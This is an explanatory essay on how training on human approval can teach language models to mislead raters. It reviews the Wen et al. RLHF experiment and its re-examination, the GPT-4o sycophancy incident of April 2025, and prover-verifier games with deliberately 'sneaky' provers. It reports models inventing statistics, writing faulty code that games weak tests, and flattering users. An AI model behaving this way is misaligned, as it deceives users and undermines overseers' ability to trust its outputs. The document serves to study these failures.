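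### The 2024 experiment and its re-examination

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

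The researchers used two reward models for the stories. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

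| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the answers more accurate. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and some cited convincing statistics that the model had made up. Faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote, and the programs' code was more tangled. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the result.

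Researchers often cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems. The model was trained to answer questions about stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training software cut the stories off after fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story. Since the model being trained usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the model could raise its score almost only by arguing more persuasively.

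Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before it answered, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the choice of model or the added reasoning also affected the original result.

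They did not repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on length may have encouraged dense code. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of their article, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that such cuts are common in practice and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people with no time to check a long text. The second argument is a reasonable defence of the restricted reward model, but it does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer.

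The figures in the table still show how often people accepted these models' wrong answers, but they are poor evidence of how much a normal training process misleads people. Neither group tested a model that had the full story while its reward model did not. That setup would be closest to an expert system rated by people who don't know the subject.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that two small models became more indifferent to truth after training on human preferences. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products through feedback from users.

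### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

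The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment did not measure how much each change contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the new version based on the users' reactions.

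The trial with users could easily miss the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If people reward flattery during training, a flattering model will also do well in a trial that counts their approval. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can tell at once whether the reply is encouraging, but may not know for a year whether it was good advice. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even if users like the model.

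### Rewards from results that a program can check

A developer can replace human approval with a program that gives a reward when, for example, an answer matches a known solution or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training models, recommends this wherever possible because such rewards are cheap, consistent and hard to raise through flattery. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) credits the method with large gains in mathematics and programming.

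The tests still have to cover what the user wants. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward also came from tests, but only from the two easiest for each problem. When the researchers instead rewarded actual correctness, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But no program can score the answers to most requests for advice or a good essay.

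A model can also learn to produce right answers that people cannot follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, often solving the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately. Rewarding correctness can therefore reduce error verifiability, which is how much an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

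### Training answers for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, earned a reward for writing solutions that convinced the verifier, but the solutions had to be correct when it played the "helpful" role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" one. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these solutions, and repeated the process for several rounds.

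The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, although it had been trained only to convince a small model. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, while one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to follow.

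The resulting model was less accurate, solving about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only on correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided nearly all of this loss by using two models. A solver found the answer, and a translator rewrote the solution, without changing the answer, in a form that a small verifier could check. In their test with older, smaller models, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. But the translator also preserved the solver's wrong answers, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people could recognise them.

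Both methods used school mathematics problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to these problems would also write them in other subjects, but they did not test this. The underlying theory also assumes a checker that carries out every step exactly. But people can misjudge a check even when they know which one to make, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

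### Giving the raters help

Another remedy is to give raters help from AI, such as search results, criticism of an answer or a debate between two models. Such help has had mixed results, as described earlier, and it has to be good enough to change which answer most raters prefer. If it raised the share of raters who choose the honest program in the bank-statement example from 20% to 45%, training at β = 2 would still increase the share of programs that hide the gap from 10% to about 14%. If 55% of raters chose the honest program, the share of programs that hide the gap would fall from 10% to about 7%.

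The type of help raters get also matters. A rater who looks at the three unreadable lines has a good reason to reward the honest program, while one who copies another model's verdict only passes on that model's judgement, including any errors it shares with the model being trained.

### The argument from the history of science

People have often reached truths that nobody could check at the start. When Einstein published general relativity in 1915, few people could follow the mathematics. But the theory predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight about twice as far as a calculation from Newton's physics suggested. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and the results favoured Einstein's prediction. Anyone could compare the numbers without understanding the theory. Similarly, a patient can benefit from a medicine without knowing how it works, and doctors can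 test whether it works in a trial.

This suggests that people could train systems more capable than themselves by rewarding predictions that come true and inventions that work, without having to judge the reasoning in advance. It is a good argument for questions that an experiment can settle, and it extends checkable rewards well beyond mathematics and code.

But some outcomes come too late to be useful in training. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists accepted this only in the 1960s, after new evidence from the sea floor. Waiting can also be dangerous, because the first clear evidence that a method for controlling AI systems fails on much more capable ones might be an accident.

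Scientists sometimes judge work before its outcome is known by reviewing one another's papers, but peer review is also a form of approval and has similar faults. Reviewers in several fields accepted striking results that failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Investors also judge ideas before anyone knows whether they work, but they put money into them and lose it if the ideas fail. A developer could similarly reward a model for accurate forecasts of experiments that finish soon, then use its forecasts of slower ones. This provides some of the benefit earlier, but nobody can confirm in time that a model that forecasts quick experiments well also forecasts slow ones well.

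Other questions have no outcome that could show which answer is right. Philosophers have made progress on some of these by arguing over long periods, and much of that progress depended on people who wanted to be right and would admit a mistake. Rewarding approval does not select for those qualities, because a model can earn the reward just as well by sounding as if it had them.
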